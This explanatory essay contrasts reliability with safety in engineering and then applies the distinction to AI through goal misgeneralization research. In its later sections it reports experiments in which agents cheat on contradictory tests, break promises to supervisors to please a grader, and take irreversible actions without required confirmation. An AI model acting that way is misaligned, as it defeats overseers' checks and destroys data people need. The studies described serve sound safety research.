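# When reliability and safety pull in opposite directions for AI systems

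## What reliability and safety mean, and how they can conflict

Engineers want machines, software and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be both reliable and safe. A system is reliable if it consistently does what its specification calls for, and safe if it does not cause losses that people find unacceptable. The two properties often improve together. For example, a car whose brakes rarely fail is, other things equal, a safer car. But they are separate properties, and in some systems improving one makes the other worse.

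The distinction between reliability and safety matters in practice because tests of AI systems commonly measure whether a system completes its task. An agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a series of actions, could complete every task it receives but do damage along the way, or complete a task it should have abandoned. Its completion score would not show either problem.

Engineers were arguing about how reliability relates to safety long before anyone built AI agents. In the 1950s, aerospace engineers working on military aircraft and ballistic missiles created a discipline called System Safety. It developed alongside reliability engineering, which concentrates on keeping parts from breaking, and engineers still disagree about whether reliability engineering already covers what System Safety is meant to do.

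### Definitions

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson makes the best-known case for treating reliability and safety as separate properties. Her argument depends on exact definitions.

Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something will behave as its requirements specify for a given length of time and under given conditions. Engineers often express it as the mean time between failures. The time and conditions matter because any hardware will break if someone treats it badly enough or waits long enough. Suppose a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes were reliable because they worked as designed, but safety required them to stop the car in a shorter distance than they were designed for.

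A part or system fails when it does not perform its intended function, and its requirements define that function. A part can therefore do something disastrous without failing, if its requirements called for it. Where nobody has stated or assumed any requirements, nothing counts as a failure, and the system is neither reliable nor unreliable. A claim that a system is reliable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the function the system performs reliably.

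Safety is the absence of accidents, and an accident is an event that causes an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Leveson includes the loss of equipment, a mission, money or information, as well as death and injury. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss. For example, a ferry at sea with its bow doors open is in a hazardous state even if it arrives safely. The concept lets engineers work on removing hazards directly, whether or not any part has failed.

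A requirement states what a system is for, and a constraint limits the acceptable ways of achieving it. A chemical plant's requirement is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not expose bystanders to toxins while doing so. Safety is part of the mission in air traffic control and health care, but in most other systems it is only a constraint. Those systems can achieve their mission perfectly while violating the safety constraint.

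### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

The Mars Polar Lander spacecraft crashed while descending to the surface of Mars, even though its landing legs and onboard software both met their requirements. As the legs unfolded, they produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The programmers had been told to assume that such a signal meant touchdown, so the software shut down the descent engines, which caused the crash.

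Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, in which the loss arises from the way the parts affect each other and there may be no failed part. In a component failure accident, something breaks, and engineers usually treat the breakage as random. Better parts help prevent breakage, but they would not have saved the lander, because that required someone to notice how leg deployment and engine control would interact. Leveson expects interaction accidents to become more common as designs grow too complicated for their designers to anticipate every combination.

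The lander as a whole was unreliable, since it was meant to land and did not. Its failure therefore shows only that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. A chemical plant, however, can be reliable as a whole and still unsafe. It can turn out its product on schedule for decades while leaking poison into the neighborhood, continually or occasionally.

Her example at the level of organizations is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized, killing 193 people. The people who designed the ship and the harbor, planned the cargo and set the schedule had each made decisions that were reasonable given what they knew, but none of them could see how those decisions would combine. The ferry was not on its usual route, and because the ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the upper deck at high tide, the crew had filled the forward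 ballast tanks to lower the bow. The car deck had no dividers, which made loading easy but let water run freely to one side. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, and no indicator light showed their position. These facts support the argument about interactions, but the crew member whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin, which is a failure by the definition above. The accident involved both a failure and interactions between decisions, as many real accidents probably do.

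The reverse combination, safe but unreliable, is easiest to find among people. An operator who ignores a written procedure is acting unreliably, because following the procedure is the specified behavior. This can cause an accident, but it can also prevent one when the procedure is wrong for the circumstances. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators followed the instructions from their training, and that contributed to the accident. Managers tend to praise operators for breaking the rules when things go well and punish them for being unreliable when things go badly.

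This point has caused a dispute with sociologists who study "high reliability organizations", their name for aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations with long records of few disasters. These researchers noticed that good crews sometimes break rules to avert an accident, and they counted this as part of the crews' reliability. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) agree that crews do this but argue that the behavior is safe yet unreliable. The distinction matters to them because an organization that sets out to build a "culture of reliability" may get a workforce that dependably does its assigned jobs and still have accidents when those jobs conflict with safety.

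Safety also depends on things outside the object itself. Leveson has illustrated this elsewhere with a gun. Firing it away from oneself in the middle of a large deserted area is safe, but doing the same in a crowded shopping mall is not, even though the gun is equally reliable in both places. The definition of reliability does mention "given conditions", but those are conditions that affect whether the gun fires, such as sand in the mechanism, and a crowd doesn't affect that.

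The safety of software also depends on the system around it. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software worked safely, but when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory, the new rocket was lost on its first flight. Dulac and colleagues write that an engineer can inspect a single valve to learn whether it is reliable, but not whether the plant is safe. By the same reasoning, an AI model is safe or unsafe only in combination with its tools, its permissions and the people who use its output.

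### When raising one lowers the other

So far this shows only that a system can have one property without the other. Leveson also makes the stronger claim that engineers sometimes have to give up some reliability to get more safety, or the reverse. Three of her cases need separate discussion because they do not all work in the same way.

Take a pressurized tank. Strengthening it makes it more reliable: it ruptures less often. When it does rupture, however, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse. Whether the change is bad for safety depends on how the two effects balance, which a little arithmetic shows. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is

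$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{rupture}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{rupture}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original tank has a 1% chance of rupturing in a year and that 10% of ruptures kill somebody. The yearly chance of a fatal rupture is then 0.1%. The stronger tank ruptures half as often, but 30% of its ruptures are deadly, so its yearly chance is 0.15%. It is twice as reliable, measured by the average time between failures, but more dangerous. If only 15% of its ruptures were deadly, the yearly chance would be 0.075%, and the stronger tank would be safer than the original. The example therefore supports only what Leveson claims, that more serious damage *may* result.

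Her next case is a choice during operation. Many systems have a fail-safe state they can switch to, in which they do no harm, usually because they have given up the task. When something looks wrong, the designer's rule can put the system in that state, which protects people and property, or keep it working toward its objective at a greater risk of an accident. If the requirement is to finish the job, every switch to the fail-safe state counts against reliability, including those that later prove unnecessary. Designers of AI agents face the same choice when an agent encounters a situation it cannot interpret.

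The starkest example is a nuclear weapon, which is required to detonate on command under the constraint that it never detonate otherwise. The surest way to satisfy the constraint is not to build the weapon. If it is built, the most effective protections against accidental detonation also make it less likely to detonate when ordered. For example, an interlock that blocks stray signals in the firing path will occasionally block a real one, and each additional interlock is another component that must work for the weapon to detonate.

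Other examples from the same literature are weaker evidence that safety conflicts with *reliability*, because strictly speaking they are conflicts between safety and output. Air traffic controllers can handle more flights if they let aircraft fly closer together, but this reduces the margin for error. Dulac and colleagues observe that the accident rate on aircraft carriers would fall if navies slowed the landings and allowed only the most experienced pilots to land, and only in perfect weather, but then the crews would not be training for combat. These become conflicts with reliability when a requirement fixes the number of flights per hour or the conditions in which pilots must be able to land, as requirements generally do.

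Safety requirements can also conflict with each other. The doors of an automated train must not open unless the train is stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency evacuation. Both rules protect passengers, so a designer who asks for "more safety" in the doors hasn't specified which rule should give way.

### Is safety a kind of reliability?

Many computer scientists and process engineers have never accepted that reliability and safety conflict, and in one respect their position is stronger than the opposing one.

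The most developed account of this distinction is a vocabulary that specialists in fault-tolerant computing began assembling in 1980. The 2004 version, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists reliability and safety as attributes of dependability, which is roughly the ability to deliver service that others can justifiably trust. Reliability is "continuity of correct service", and safety is "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment". A minor failure does harm about equal to the benefit the system normally provides, while a catastrophic failure does harm that is orders of magnitude larger, or too large to compare. A fail-safe system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor.

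*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier research report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, ties the two attributes together more tightly. It sorts the conditions a system can be in into correct service, incorrect service without a catastrophe, and catastrophe. Reliability measures how long the system stays in correct service. Safety measures how long it stays in either of the first two conditions, which the report merges into a single "safe" state. The report therefore describes safety as "reliability with respect to catastrophic failures".

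The mathematics is simple and has a consequence worth drawing out. Write $R(t)$ for the probability that the system has had no failure of any kind by time $t$, and $S(t)$ for the probability that it has had no catastrophic failure by then. Every catastrophic failure is a failure, so

$$S(t) \geq R(t).$$

On these definitions, perfect reliability is sufficient for safety, because a system that never fails never fails catastrophically. Leveson flatly denies that reliability is sufficient. As reliability approaches certainty, so does safety, but short of perfection the inequality allows the two to move in opposite directions. In the invented tank example, $R$ over one year rises from 0.99 to 0.995 while $S$ falls from 0.999 to 0.9985. Defining safety as a kind of reliability therefore does not remove the conflict, and the computer scientists acknowledge this. Avižienis and colleagues say in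 the 2004 taxonomy that some attributes conflict, with availability (readiness for correct service) and safety as one of their examples, and that designers must make trade-offs.

The claim that perfect reliability brings safety is compatible with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander because of how the taxonomy defines "failure". A service fails when it does not do what the system is for, even if it complies with the written specification, which can itself contain a fault. By that definition, the lander's specification was faulty, the lander failed, and no disaster can happen when everything goes right. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "failure" means.

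In *Process Automation Reliability vs. Safety*, William Mostia asks what the slogan that reliability does not equal safety could mean in a chemical plant or refinery, where much of the protection comes from dedicated safety equipment. A safety instrumented system, for example, monitors pressure or temperature and shuts the process down when a reading crosses a limit. These systems must be reliable. The reliability of ordinary equipment matters too, because a pump that breaks less often causes fewer emergencies for the safety system to handle and keeps maintenance workers away from dangerous machinery. Mostia concludes that "the more reliable a facility is, the safer it is".

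He concedes that safety systems that often trip and stop production will not seem reliable to anyone. He blames this mostly on poor design, and a calculation shows why he has a point. Suppose that on any given check, a pressure sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance of reporting a false one. Suppose also that sensors err independently, which real ones do not always do.

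| Arrangement | Misses a real emergency | Stops the plant for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can stop the plant | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three sensors, any two can stop the plant | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Adding a second sensor that can stop the plant by itself makmissed emergencies a hundred times rarer but nearly doubles false alarms, so the plant is safer but produces less. With three sensors and a majority vote, both missed emergencies and false alarms are rarer than with a single sensor. The conflict in the two-sensor design was therefore partly due to having too few sensors. Some trade-off remains, since the two-sensor design still misses fewer emergencies than the vote does, but the conflict is much milder and the remedy is to pay for another sensor.

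A case in Leveson's own book fits Mostia's view rather well. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, the US Navy set up a program called SUBSAFE, which certifies only the parts of a submarine that keep water out and allow it to surface. In January 2005, the USS *San Francisco* ran head-on into an underwater mountain. One crew member died and several were injured, but the pressure hull held, the emergency system that blows water out of the ballast tanks worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power. Very high reliability in a few well-chosen functions can thus save a submarine and most of its crew. The Navy first chose those functions and decided that the SUBSAFE requirements take priority, even when program managers complain that the requirements will keep them from delivering new submarines.

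### Other goals and wrong requirements

Leveson and her colleagues have two answers to all this, and they do not have equal force against both opponents.

One reason reliability and safety can conflict is that most systems have goals other than safety. Dulac and colleagues argue that the organizations in the high-reliability studies were unusual because safety was their only goal or close to it. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its flights in bad weather with little consequence. Most organizations exist to produce something, and their staff can be highly reliable at producing it while compromising safety. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA issued its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a construction milestone for the International Space Station, while managers were saying that safety came first. A space agency that put safety above everything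 else would never launch a spacecraft, so people have to decide how much risk to accept, and the reliability of the parts does not settle that decision.

This is a good argument against the view that a smoothly running facility must be safe. It is weaker against Mostia's narrower point about equipment that exists only to protect. It doesn't count against the taxonomy, which defines safety as freedom from catastrophic failure and so already allows for a system that is excellent at production but poor at avoiding catastrophe.

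According to Dulac and colleagues, most accidents involving software trace back to errors in the requirements. The program did what its programmers intended, but somebody had misunderstood what it ought to do in some circumstance. This judgment comes from people who have spent their careers on accident reports, but they give no count, so the word "most" deserves some caution. If they are even roughly right, the idea of a reliable safety function has a problem, because a function can reliably meet requirements that are wrong. For example, a shutdown system with excellent sensors but the wrong pressure limit won't protect anyone, and testing it against its requirements won't reveal the error because the system meets them.

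Defenders of the taxonomy can say that it covers this case, since it counts a wrong specification as a fault and the consequences as failures. But such a broad definition is hard to apply in advance. Avižienis and colleagues admit that people may recognize this sort of failure only after it has happened, perhaps from its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable". They also report that, as of 2004, evaluating safety against accidental design faults was generally considered unfeasible or not to yield meaningful results, for lack of an accepted basis in probability theory. So $S(t)$ is well defined in theory, but nobody had an accepted way to calculate it in advance for the accidents that Leveson worries about most. Her narrower definition of failure is less elegant, but an engineer can apply it before an accident happens.

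Mostia criticizes companies that do only the minimum needed to reach a calculated safety target. This approach presupposes perfect knowledge of the risks and the systems, a presumption he calls hubris. In practice, he and Leveson disagree less than their slogans suggest.

### Reliable at what?

Some of the dispute is about vocabulary. In *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2015) quotes a colleague's observation that the two main aerospace standards for safety assessment use terms that do not match the taxonomy. He agrees that aerospace engineers should use the language of the rules they must obey. A year later, somebody asked the same list whether "reliable" implies "safe". Ladkin answered with the example of a system consisting of a person tied to a chair, an excellent shot who means to kill that person, and a rifle. The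 system is unsafe if the rifle is reliable and safe if the rifle never works. Ricque (2016), in *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?*, replied that he would stick to Laprie's taxonomy.

Both men could be right, and asking "reliable at what?" shows how. Applied to the cases so far, the question gives answers like these:

| Case | Reliable at | Unreliable at |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | Stopping the engines when the leg signal arrives | Landing intact |
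| Chemical plant that leaks | Making chemicals | Keeping toxins away from its neighbors |
| Operator who breaks a bad procedure | Preventing an accident, at least that once | Following the written steps |
| Rifle that always fires | Firing | Nothing that anyone asked of it |

In the first three rows, the paradox disappears once somebody names the functions. The plant is reliable at one function and unreliable at another, and its owners had been measuring only the first. The remedy is to write the constraint down as a further requirement and measure that too.

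Some reliability engineers now propose doing this for AI. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability means nothing without a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and evidence that fits both. Their definition of failure covers wrong results and also unacceptable ways of working, such as breaking a policy, acting without authorization, leaking private data or using a tool unsafely. On their account, an AI system that finds its reasoning incomplete and hands the question to a person has behaved reliably, although it would lose marks on a test that scored only finished answers. They also describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing, but as with the Mars Polar Lander,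 no part seems to have failed when examined alone.

This broad definition removes much of the conflict, and it is the sensible one to use when writing a specification. But even when a specification names both of the weapon's functions, "detonates on command" and "never detonates otherwise", the same interlocks still serve both, and making them better at one can make them worse at the other. Adding hardware sometimes eases this problem, as the third sensor did. The problem with the tank also remains, because counting failures doesn't measure how bad each one is, however carefully we define them.

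A rifle's reliability conflicts with safety because its function is to cause harm. It has no second function that better engineering could protect, so making it more reliable makes it more dangerous to the person it is aimed at. An AI system can be in the same position when it competently pursues the wrong goal, or when the person instructing it means to hurt someone. Reliability then makes the system more effective at whatever purpose it serves, so safety has to come from changing that purpose, limiting what the system can reach, or being able to stop it.

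The hardest conflict to remove comes from constraints that nobody has written down. Reliability can only be measured against something that has been specified, and Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition of failure as a central problem for AI. An agent with access to email, files and payments can do harm in many ways, whereas a chemical plant has relatively few ways to poison its neighbors, and each new permission gives the agent more. The task is usually easy to state and score, so developers can improve completion quickly while the unwritten constraints go unmeasured. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI agents delegated work to other agents down a chain of command. In some of these hierarchies, unauthorized actions became more common as the chain grew longer, even when the agents completed more of their tasks, so a developer who looked only at completion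 would have chosen the longer chain.

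## Competent pursuit of a goal that generalized wrongly

A developer can state the right objective, reward a system only for meeting it, and still end up with a system that pursues something else. This can happen when two goals lead to the same behavior throughout training, because training then doesn't determine which one the system learns. The difference appears only in a new setting, where the system may skillfully pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It is probably the clearest way that competence can make an AI system more dangerous, but most of the evidence comes from experiments designed to produce it.

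### A correct objective and a wrong goal

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good outcomes. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran to the end of the level as skillfully as before and generally ignored the coin. Its reliability at reaching the end did not extend to collecting coins, and no training score could have revealed the difference.

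*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that covers any learning system. Goal misgeneralization occurs in a new setting if the system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires there, but its behavior fits some other goal instead. A system counts as capable of a task if it needs little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behavior fits a goal if an observer can view the system as doing the corresponding task well without further tuning. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

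In goal misgeneralization, the system still acts competently, which distinguishes it from a capability failure, in which the system stops working. Shah and colleagues show both with the same agent, which earns rewards in a simulated 3D world for visiting colored spheres in the correct order. In training, it could learn the order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed this bot around the obstacles and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them.

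In goal misspecification, designers give the system an objective that doesn't match what they want, so it can score well and still disappoint them. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback was correct but consistent with more than one goal, and the system scores badly even on the objective used to train it.

It can be hard to tell whether a model's goal generalized wrongly or its training objective was misspecified. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human ratings, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to "give an informative answer" from harmless questions and applied that goal to a harmful one. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such answers, which would make this a misspecified objective. Shah and colleagues list the case only as a possible example of a goal that generalized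 wrongly.

### Two axes of robustness

The distinction is older than these experiments. In a short forum post, *2-D Robustness* (2019), Vladimir Mikulik objects to treating robustness as a single quantity that measures how well a system keeps working when conditions change. He proposes two axes: whether the system's capabilities survive the change, and whether its objective still matches the intended one. He describes two ways to fail, breaking down and competently achieving the wrong thing. Crossing the axes gives four combinations:

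| | Goal still matches the intended one | Goal has departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities hold up** | Does the intended task in the new setting | Skillfully does something else, like the CoinRun agent |
| **Capabilities break down** | Fumbles the right task | Fumbles the wrong task |

Systems in the two bottom cells can look identical from outside, because confused behavior reveals little about a system's aim. Better capabilities move a system from the bottom row to the top. That is progress in the left column, but in the right column it can turn harmless confusion into effective work toward the wrong goal. Mikulik concludes that for some systems "we'd rather the system get totally confused in new situations". Confusion is still a poor substitute for a fail-safe state, because nobody has checked that what a confused system does is harmless.

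He also admits that the two axes have no obvious measure. In reply, a reader suggested inferring from the system's behavior which reward it seems to pursue, training a fresh system to do equally well by that reward, and counting the training steps this takes. The count would measure how much competence the original system kept, whatever its goal.

### The early experiments

Langosco and colleagues repeated the CoinRun result in other games. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is an odd sort of error, because the training hadn't established whether the goal was defined by color or shape.

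In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

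To separate purposeful behavior from mere malfunction, the researchers compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the system takes through its environment:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The left-hand sum is the probability of the path if the system is an agent pursuing some reward function $R$. The right-hand sum is its probability if the system is a "device" that follows some fixed rule $d$ without optimizing anything. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward function or rule is beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little reward in the new setting and, on average over its paths, $p_{\text{agt}} > p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, the calculated probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a system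 that walked to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that had memorized a single route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues showed that the effect can occur without a moved object, and even without reinforcement learning. They trained one agent to collect apples in a world with monsters, where it could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step test episodes, the agent kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. They also gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, which required asking the user for the missing values. Gopher then asked "What's 6?" when told to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

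### The argument that competence multiplies harm

From these pieces one can build an argument that greater competence is sometimes worse:

1. A system's capabilities can carry over to a new setting when its intended goal does not.
2. In some setting that the system actually meets, the goal it learned departs from the intended one in a way that causes losses.
3. Those losses grow with how effectively the system pursues the learned goal.
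4. Therefore, if the learned goal stays the same, a more capable system causes greater losses.

A company might use an agent to delete obsolete customer records. In every training case, a record with no activity for two years was obsolete, so the agent learned to delete inactive records. The company then takes over a pension business with 1,000 records that are still needed but that nobody has touched in years. An agent that completes 60% of the deletions it attempts destroys 600 of them, and one that completes 99% destroys 990. Both agents learned the same wrong goal, but the second is better at finding the right database, recovering from errors and finishing the task.

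In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain how this could happen in a system that plans. Suppose one learned part predicts the outcome of each action and another scores those predicted outcomes. Better predictions would normally reduce capability failures, but if the scoring part has a systematic bias, they let the system plan more competently toward the wrong outcome. An engineer who improved only the predictions would see better results in every familiar setting but could be making results worse in unfamiliar ones.

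The conclusion depends on the goal staying the same. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent has learned the wrong rule, $c$ the share of attempted deletions it completes, and $N$ the number of live records at stake. Then

$$\text{expected records lost} = q \times c \times N.$$

If $q$ is 10% for both agents, the weaker one loses 60 records on average and the stronger one loses 99. But if the stronger agent is also more likely to have learned the right rule, it can be safer. Its average loss falls below 60 records when its $q$ is below about 6.1%. Much of the disagreement about goal misgeneralization is about how $q$ changes as systems improve.

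### Can capability and goal be separated?

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest recent evidence of this failure. The researchers first taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when a question is labeled A and refuses when it is labeled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. At first the model chose each character about equally often. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on questions labeled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on questions labeled B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

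The training had selected Alice, including the refusals. The model could still answer the questions, so its failure under label B was not a loss of capability. The setup is deliberately artificial, and a refusal is hardly a dangerous goal, so the experiment shows only that reward on one set of tasks can select bad behavior on another.

Outside such constructions, the two axes do not seem to be independent. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes giving language models further training on harmless web and coding tasks. This training made Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash more capable but also more willing to carry out harmful tasks. Its success rate on one set of agent tasks rose by 33%. On a separate test with harmful coding tasks, the attack success rate rose by 28% and refusals fell by 17%.

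Greater competence can also make an agent less likely to pursue the wrong goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that propose targets for themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that better estimates reduce failures of both competence and goals, because making them is a skill and they lead the agent to reject bad targets.

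A more basic objection is that nobody can separate capabilities from goals by watching behavior. A bad planner with a sensible goal may act exactly like a perfect planner with a strange one. Commenters on *2-D Robustness* argued over this, and one replied that people usually have more to go on than behavior. Researchers can retrain or re-prompt a system and see whether the failure goes away. If a robot's goal is written in its code, they can also see that the robot failed because its search didn't find a good path. This seems like a sufficient answer for practical purposes, though some cases remain ambiguous. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) mentions a classifier that learned to call tumors malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. One could say either that it competently pursued the wrong target or that it was incompetent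 at diagnosis.

### How often does the learned goal depart from the intended one?

Theory establishes only that an AI system can competently pursue a goal that generalized wrongly. According to a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), training in environments that are ambiguous between the intended objective and a substantially different one may produce an agent that pursues the other objective in new settings. The lemma does not establish how often this happens.

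In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. But when the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region near the corner, the agent still relied on location until that region was quite large. Knowing what to vary is also difficult. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, stay fixed throughout training, and developers cannot anticipate all of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates part of the search for what to vary by choosing training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. This helped the agents learn the intended goal.

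Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question more systematically by training 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes. Most were trained on one object and then on another. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairings. A simple score for each object predicted which one an agent would favor about 90% of the time, even when the choice was new to the agent. Shape usually mattered more than color. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second stage, which had rewarded something else. If larger systems behave like this, corrective training late in development could leave an earlier goal partly in place. However, these are tiny agents in toy mazes, and the same regularity let Brown and Young predict much of the behavior from the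 training history.

Predicting how training will generalize is harder for language models. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For each of 49 values, they trained copies of four models to follow that value, then measured how each copy's adherence to 66 values shifted. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the shifts, so it gives developers little basis for expecting two values to strengthen each other. The best methods, which used the models' internal activity, reached 0.45.

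The most direct evidence about a leading company's model concerns the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output. A model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

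The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24% respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The researchers limit their claims to the tasks they tested. If the original grader sometimes rewarded the wrong thing, a misspecified objective also contributed.

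Agents can also apply a goal too broadly without any further training. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told Claude models to skip confirmation during trivial coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The agents wrote notes for later sessions, and many of these notes recorded the request as a standing rule. When a user asked for speed on a single task, only 32 of 575 notes limited the request to that task. With the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took irreversible actions without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of simulated high-stakes episodes, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35% to 58%. Without them, the rates were below 1%. This fits the definition of goal misgeneralization only loosely, because the goal comes from a note and not from training. The scenarios were also designed to bring out harm. But the company in the invented example would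 lose its pension records in much the same way.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that a tendency to cheat, learned in training, carried over only partially to new settings.

### Does a better system keep the wrong goal?

Ngo and colleagues argue that understanding a goal is different from adopting it, so a more capable model may understand better what people want and still not pursue it. The training algorithm selects the model's goals; the model doesn't choose them after reflecting on its designers' wishes. Training favors whatever scores well and whatever the model learns most easily, and a desirable goal has no special advantage in this process.

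The evidence is mixed. Liang and colleagues had agents repair outdated software tests, a legitimate job, and keep notes on how they did it. The agents then attempted coding tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so that they could pass only by cheating. The increase in cheating with notes was larger for newer models within each family:

| Model | Cheating without notes | Change with notes |
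|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 28–30% | +4 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 28–30% | +16 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 28–30% | +19 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 29% | +45 points |
| Fable 5 | 18% | +1 point |

The notes barely affected Fable 5, the strongest model in the table. The results up to Opus 4.8 alone would have suggested that capability makes the problem steadily worse. The experiment can't show whether the notes had so little effect on Fable 5 because it was more capable or because Anthropic had trained it differently.

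*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found similarly mixed results in simulated stock trading. Recent models largely kept to their stated goal even under adversarial pressure, which older models often had not. But when the researchers had them continue from the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from its goal, they often drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. The o3 results are more worrying, because the continued training meant to improve the model's capabilities also made it more responsive to the grader.

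So the goal changes as models improve, and it can move toward the intended goal or away from it. This weakens any general claim that capability brings harm, but it does not show that a particular upgrade is safe. A developer would have to measure the goals of each new model.

### Does more skill always do more damage?

The agent that followed the wrong bot fits the argument well, because its competent following earned a large negative reward when random movement would usually have earned about 0 or 1. The case of Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent is more complicated. It was rewarded for chopping trees, which regrow more slowly when few are left. While the agent was clumsy, the forest survived. As it improved, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until further learning taught it to chop sustainably. Greater competence first caused the damage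 and later repaired it. The repair was possible because the agent kept receiving correct feedback and the trees could grow back. In a version where trees could not regrow once they were all gone, the agent cut them all down.

Other wrong goals do little harm however well a system pursues them. The key collector wasted some time, and Gopher asked a silly question. The harm depends on the goal and on what the system can reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a related result about optimizing incomplete objectives, but it relies on assumptions about what the objective leaves out.

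The damage also depends on supervision. If someone notices after 100 pension records have been destroyed and can stop the agent at once, the 60% agent and the 99% agent do the same damage, though the 99% agent may do it faster. They destroy 600 and 990 records respectively only if nobody checks until the job is over.

### Would anyone deploy such a system?

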